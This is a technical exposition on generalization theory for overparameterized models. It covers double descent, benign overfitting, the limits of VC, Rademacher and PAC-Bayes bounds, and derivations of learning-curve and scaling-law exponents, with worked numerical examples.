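The formula for small p is the earlier one for Gaussian least squares. For large p, the r² term arises because n examples give information about only n of the p directions, and the shortest solution is zero in the rest. The σ² term comes from fitting the noise. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) derive the large-sample version of both formulas without assuming Gaussian inputs in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*.

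When the number of parameters p is close to the number of examples n, there is little choice among solutions that fit the training data exactly. The training inputs barely vary in some direction, and fitting the noise there takes very large coefficients. Adding features gives more solutions to choose from, so the smallest-norm solution has a smaller norm.

Whether the second descent is useful depends on the features. The table compares two cases with 100 examples and noise variance 1. In the first, the features are independent and r² = 4 for every p. In the second, the label is z plus noise, where z is a hidden quantity with variance 1, and each feature is z plus its own independent noise of variance 1. The entries are approximate risks above the label noise.

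| Features p | Independent features | Noisy copies of z |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 150 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 0.02 |

With independent features, the second descent reaches its lowest risk at p = 200. That model is only slightly better than predicting zero for every case, which has a risk of 4. With noisy copies, the best small model has eight features and a risk of 0.21. Models with more than about 600 features have a lower risk because each extra copy helps to average out the noise in the others. Hastie and colleagues analyse a general version of this case and find that, for natural choices of its parameters, the risk falls throughout the range p > n.

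The VC dimension is the same in both columns, so it cannot explain why one model with 10,000 features is nearly perfect and the other is nearly worthless.

Ridge regression can avoid the peak. Hastie and colleagues show that, for independent features, ridge regression with the best penalty has a lower risk than the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of p to n, and that cross-validation finds this penalty in large samples.

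### When does fitting the noise do no harm?

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a minimum-norm fit that reproduces every noisy label still has almost the lowest possible risk. They divide the inputs into uncorrelated directions and order these by variance. Overfitting is benign under three conditions:

- Only a few directions, far fewer than n, have a large variance.
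- The remaining directions far outnumber the examples, and no small group of them dominates.
- The total variance of all directions is far less than n times the largest variance.

Bartlett and colleagues count the remaining directions with an *effective rank* R, the square of the sum of their variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. If all the variances are equal, R is the number of directions. With k large-variance directions, the noise adds an excess risk of order σ²(k/n + n/R). They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so the condition that there be many weak directions is necessary as well as sufficient.

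For example, a simulation in *Optimistic Rates* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) uses 600 examples and a noise variance of 0.5. One input has variance 1 and determines the label, apart from the noise. Another 12,000 inputs are irrelevant and have variance 0.0025 each. Here k = 1 and R = 12,000, so the formula gives 0.5 × (1/600 + 600/12,000), or about 0.026. A fuller calculation puts the risk at about 0.53, compared with a minimum of 0.50, even though the model has 12,001 coefficients and fits all 600 noisy labels exactly.

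The irrelevant inputs of one example form a vector with a squared length of about 30, and the vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore fit the noise in each training label along a direction that other examples barely share. A new example's vector is almost perpendicular to all of these directions, so the fitted noise hardly affects its prediction. The irrelevant inputs also act like a ridge penalty of 30 on the informative input's coefficient, shrinking it from 1 to about 600/630, or 0.95.

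These conditions are hard to meet. If the distribution of the inputs stays fixed as n grows and the k-th variance is proportional to k^(−a), overfitting is not benign for any a above 1. It is benign if the variances follow a pattern such as 1/(k·ln²(k + 1)), whose sum is only just finite. Many more patterns of variances qualify if the number of inputs grows faster than n. The conditions also depend on measuring w by its ordinary length. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), minimising the sum of the absolute coefficients instead can give very different results for Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs.

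### A defence of VC theory

Lee and Cherkassky reject the conclusion that VC theory cannot account for double descent. In their view, the mistake is to equate the dimension with the number of parameters. For a linear model on p features whose feature vectors have length at most 1, they put the dimension at no more than

min(‖w‖², p) + 1.

While the number of parameters p is small, the VC dimension grows with p, and the model improves by reducing its training error. Past the peak in test error, the training error stays at zero and the norm of the weights falls, so the VC dimension falls too.

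They tested this on MNIST images of the digits 5 and 8, with 800 for training and 2,000 for testing. The experiment concerns classification, not regression. Their estimate for a model with zero training error is

(3d/n)·(ln(n/d) + 1),

which is Vapnik's relative bound with smaller constants and no confidence term. They set the constants by hand after looking at several data sets. As p varied, the estimate rose and fell with the test error. At 2,000 random ReLU features, the squared norm was 3.3 and the test error 3.7 per cent. Using 3.3 as the dimension, the formula gives 8.0 per cent. Replacing the factor of 3 by 1, which they prefer for clean data, gives 2.7 per cent. That is below the measured error, so the formula is then no longer an upper limit.

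Their experiments with corrupted labels fit the explanation too. With more noise, the norm and the test error were both higher, and the best small model beat the large ones.

The theory behind the estimate assumes that each feature vector has a length of at most 1. Lee and Cherkassky rescaled each feature to lie between −1 and 1, so a vector of 2,000 features can have a length of up to 45. The limit on the VC dimension grows with the squared length. If the squared length reached only 10, the limit would be 34 and the formula would give 53 per cent.

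The other gap is that limiting the norm reduces only the fat-shattering dimension, and the relative bound does not hold with that in place of the VC dimension. A valid bound follows from the Rademacher complexity instead. Suppose the feature vectors do have length at most 1, the analyst limits the norm to B in advance, and the model fits every label of +1 or −1 exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is then at most

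2B/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For B² = 3.3, n = 800 and δ = 0.05, this is 17 per cent.

### Reading the norm off the fitted model

That calculation still breaks the rule that the analyst must fix the class in advance, because the figure of 3.3 comes from the fitted model.

The union bound from structural risk minimisation solves this problem. Before seeing the data, the analyst lists the limits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on for the squared norm, and again gives the j-th limit a failure probability of δ/(j(j + 1)). After fitting, the analyst uses the smallest limit that is at least the model's squared norm.

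A squared norm of 3.3 falls under the third limit, 4, which has a failure probability of 0.05/12. The bound rises from 17 to 20 per cent, partly because the norm is rounded up and partly because the failure probability is smaller. Even a squared norm of a million would need only the 21st limit, and the logarithm in the confidence term would still be below 10.

Choosing the norm after seeing the data therefore adds little to the bound. The more serious problem is that fitting noisy labels can require a large norm. In the regression with 12,000 irrelevant inputs, fitting the noise in 600 labels takes a squared norm of about 600 × 0.5/30 = 10. The square of the Rademacher complexity is about this squared norm times the squared length of the inputs, divided by the number of examples n. That is 10 × 30/600 = 0.5, which equals the noise variance. The squared norm grows in proportion to n, so the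 complexity does not shrink with more examples.

### Bounds that grow with the sample

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that norms grew with the sample size in real networks, even without label noise. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST samples of different sizes, stopping when each network fitted 99 per cent of its examples by a set margin. As the number of examples n increased, the test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and two published norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, sixteen times as many examples cut the test error by a factor of 3.3 and raise the bounds by a factor of at least 6.6. Each training step used one example, and the bounds behaved better with larger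 batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter also prove that uniform convergence can fail no matter which class the analyst chooses. Their example is a linear classifier whose inputs each have a short informative part and a long noise part with a squared length of about 32. After one step of gradient descent, the informative part contributes 4 towards the correct label on every example. On a training example, the noise part contributes another 32, because the weights contain a copy of it. On a new example, it contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32·√(n/D), where D is the number of noise coordinates. If D is 1,000 times n, the standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier errs on about 0.004 per cent of new examples.

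Reversing the sign of the noise part in every training example gives a data set exactly as likely as the original, but the classifier's output on each of its examples is about 4 − 32 = −28, so every prediction is wrong. Uniform convergence in both directions requires that, on nearly every likely data set, every predictor in the class has an error close to its true error. Here the two errors differ by almost 1. Restricting the class to the classifiers that the method actually produces does not remove this gap, even though all of them predict new examples very well.

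They found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. Its error on new points fell roughly as n^(−0.5), yet it misclassified an entire data set made by moving each training point to the other sphere.

*Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) points out a limit of this argument. In the example, a good classifier performs badly on an unlucky data set, but a guarantee of accuracy requires only that bad predictors rarely perform well on the data.

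Their result also covers that direction. It concerns bounds on the excess risk of minimum-norm regression that depend only on the fitted model, n and δ, and do not get much worse as n grows. Any such bound that is valid for a broad set of distributions must stay above some constant for certain Gaussian ones, even though the true excess risk there falls at least as fast as 1/√n.

The proof compares two situations that lead to the same fitted models. In the first, inputs never repeat. In the second, they come from a finite list only a few times longer than the sample, so many future cases coincide with training examples. At an input that occurred once in training, the model predicts the old label, including its noise, so its expected squared error is 2σ² instead of σ². The bound has to allow for this larger error even when inputs never repeat, because the fitted model is the same in both situations.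 Repeats would be visible in the raw data, but a bound of this kind does not use them.

### A bound that survives for Gaussian regression

Zhou and colleagues show that norm-based bounds can succeed under stronger assumptions. For Gaussian inputs and noise, and leaving out smaller terms, every linear predictor w satisfies

R(w) ≤ (√R̂(w) + C(w))²,

where C(w) is the Rademacher complexity of the predictors with norm at most ‖w‖, calculated over the weak directions only. The bound is an *optimistic rate*, meaning that it tightens as the training error falls, as Vapnik's relative bound does. It holds at all norms simultaneously, so the analyst needs no list of limits.

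In the example with 12,000 irrelevant inputs, the squared norm of the exact fit is about 11.4, including the informative coefficient, so C² is 11.4 × 30/600 = 0.57. The training error is zero, so the bound on the risk is also 0.57, close to the actual risk of 0.53.

Constants matter more here than in earlier sections. An older bound of the same form has a hidden factor of 200,000·log³n in front of C². Such factors are harmless if C² shrinks to zero, but with noisy labels C² approaches the noise variance σ². Even a factor of 2 would then put the bound on the risk at twice the noise variance.

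The bound also works when a perfect fit is impossible. For ordinary least squares with half as many coefficients as examples, it gives a risk of 2σ² in large samples, which agrees with the exact formula.

The bound avoids both objections. The mirrored data sets do not matter, because the bound only limits the error of predictors with a low training error and a small norm. Gaussian inputs never repeat, which rules out the finite lists in Bartlett and Long's proof. However, the analyst must know that the data are Gaussian and what the variances of the inputs are. The full theorem also contains large correction terms. With one strong direction and δ = 0.05, it applies only from about 7,600 examples, so the figure of 0.57 for the 600 examples above is an accurate approximation but is not guaranteed.

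### Bounds for large networks

No comparable result exists for deep networks. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) notes that norm-based bounds still guarantee nothing for networks with more parameters than examples, and can even be higher for networks that generalise better. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) says the same of bounds from VC dimension, covering numbers and Rademacher complexity at practical scale.

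*PAC-Bayes* bounds are the main alternative. The analyst chooses a probability distribution over predictors before training, called the prior, and training produces another. A standard version limits the gap for a predictor drawn at random from the trained distribution to

√((K + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

where K measures how far the trained distribution has moved from the prior. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a gap of at most 0.1 requires K to be below about 990, which corresponds to roughly 1,430 bits of information. For the Inception network with 1.65 million parameters, that is less than a thousandth of a bit per parameter.

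The prior must therefore be very close to the result of training. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* observes that K becomes small enough at practical scale once the prior is optimised along the training path. The bound then depends on both that path and the class of networks. Nagarajan and Kolter show that in their examples PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly as uninformative as the other bounds.

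### Measured learning curves

VC bounds suggest that error falls as n^(−1/2), or as n^(−1) under favourable conditions. These rates apply to a fixed class whose dimension is far below n. Measured test errors often fall with a different exponent, such as 0.43 on MNIST. When the dimension exceeds n, the bounds do not limit the error, and how fast it falls can depend on how much of the task the sample has not yet covered.

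*Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives the exponent from this idea. Suppose a task consists of many separate patterns, and the k-th most common one has a frequency proportional to k^(−a), with a > 1. A set of n examples typically includes the patterns with frequencies above 1/n, which are those ranked up to about k = n^(1/a). The patterns beyond that rank have a total frequency proportional to k^(1 − a), so the error falls as n^(−(a − 1)/a). The table compares this exponent with the paper's measurements. The last column gives the increase in n that halves the error at the measured rate.

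| Tail index a | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent | Increase in n that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.231 | 0.240 | 18 times |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.340 | 7.7 times |
| 1.7 | 0.412 | 0.430 | 5.0 times |
| 1.9 | 0.474 | 0.490 | 4.1 times |
| 2.1 | 0.524 | 0.550 | 3.5 times |

Rare patterns slow learning. With a = 1.3, halving the error takes 18 times as many examples, compared with 4 times as many at the rate n^(−1/2).

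*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for language models from two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens (words or parts of words) fades with the distance between them, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. A rough argument for how these could determine the exponent is that sampling noise of order n^(−1/2) hides weak correlations, so a larger sample reveals dependencies over longer distances. The model can then use more context, and its loss falls by as much as that context reduces the uncertainty. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula has no free parameters, and it closely matched the curves of GPT-2 and LLaMA style models that they trained on the text collections TinyStories and WikiText.

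*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) instead attributes the exponents to general features of the models and tasks, such as the softmax function and the low uncertainty of the correct outputs. If so, changing the details of the data would shift the curve up or down without changing its slope. The slope measured in *Effective Frontiers* more than doubles as the tail index changes, which counts against this explanation as a general rule. This does not settle the question for large language models, where nobody can set the tail index directly.

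*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that the slope can also change with how the data are preprocessed and with whether the network learns its own features or keeps nearly fixed ones. An analyst who extrapolates a learning curve should therefore measure the slope with the same preprocessing and training method as in the planned study.
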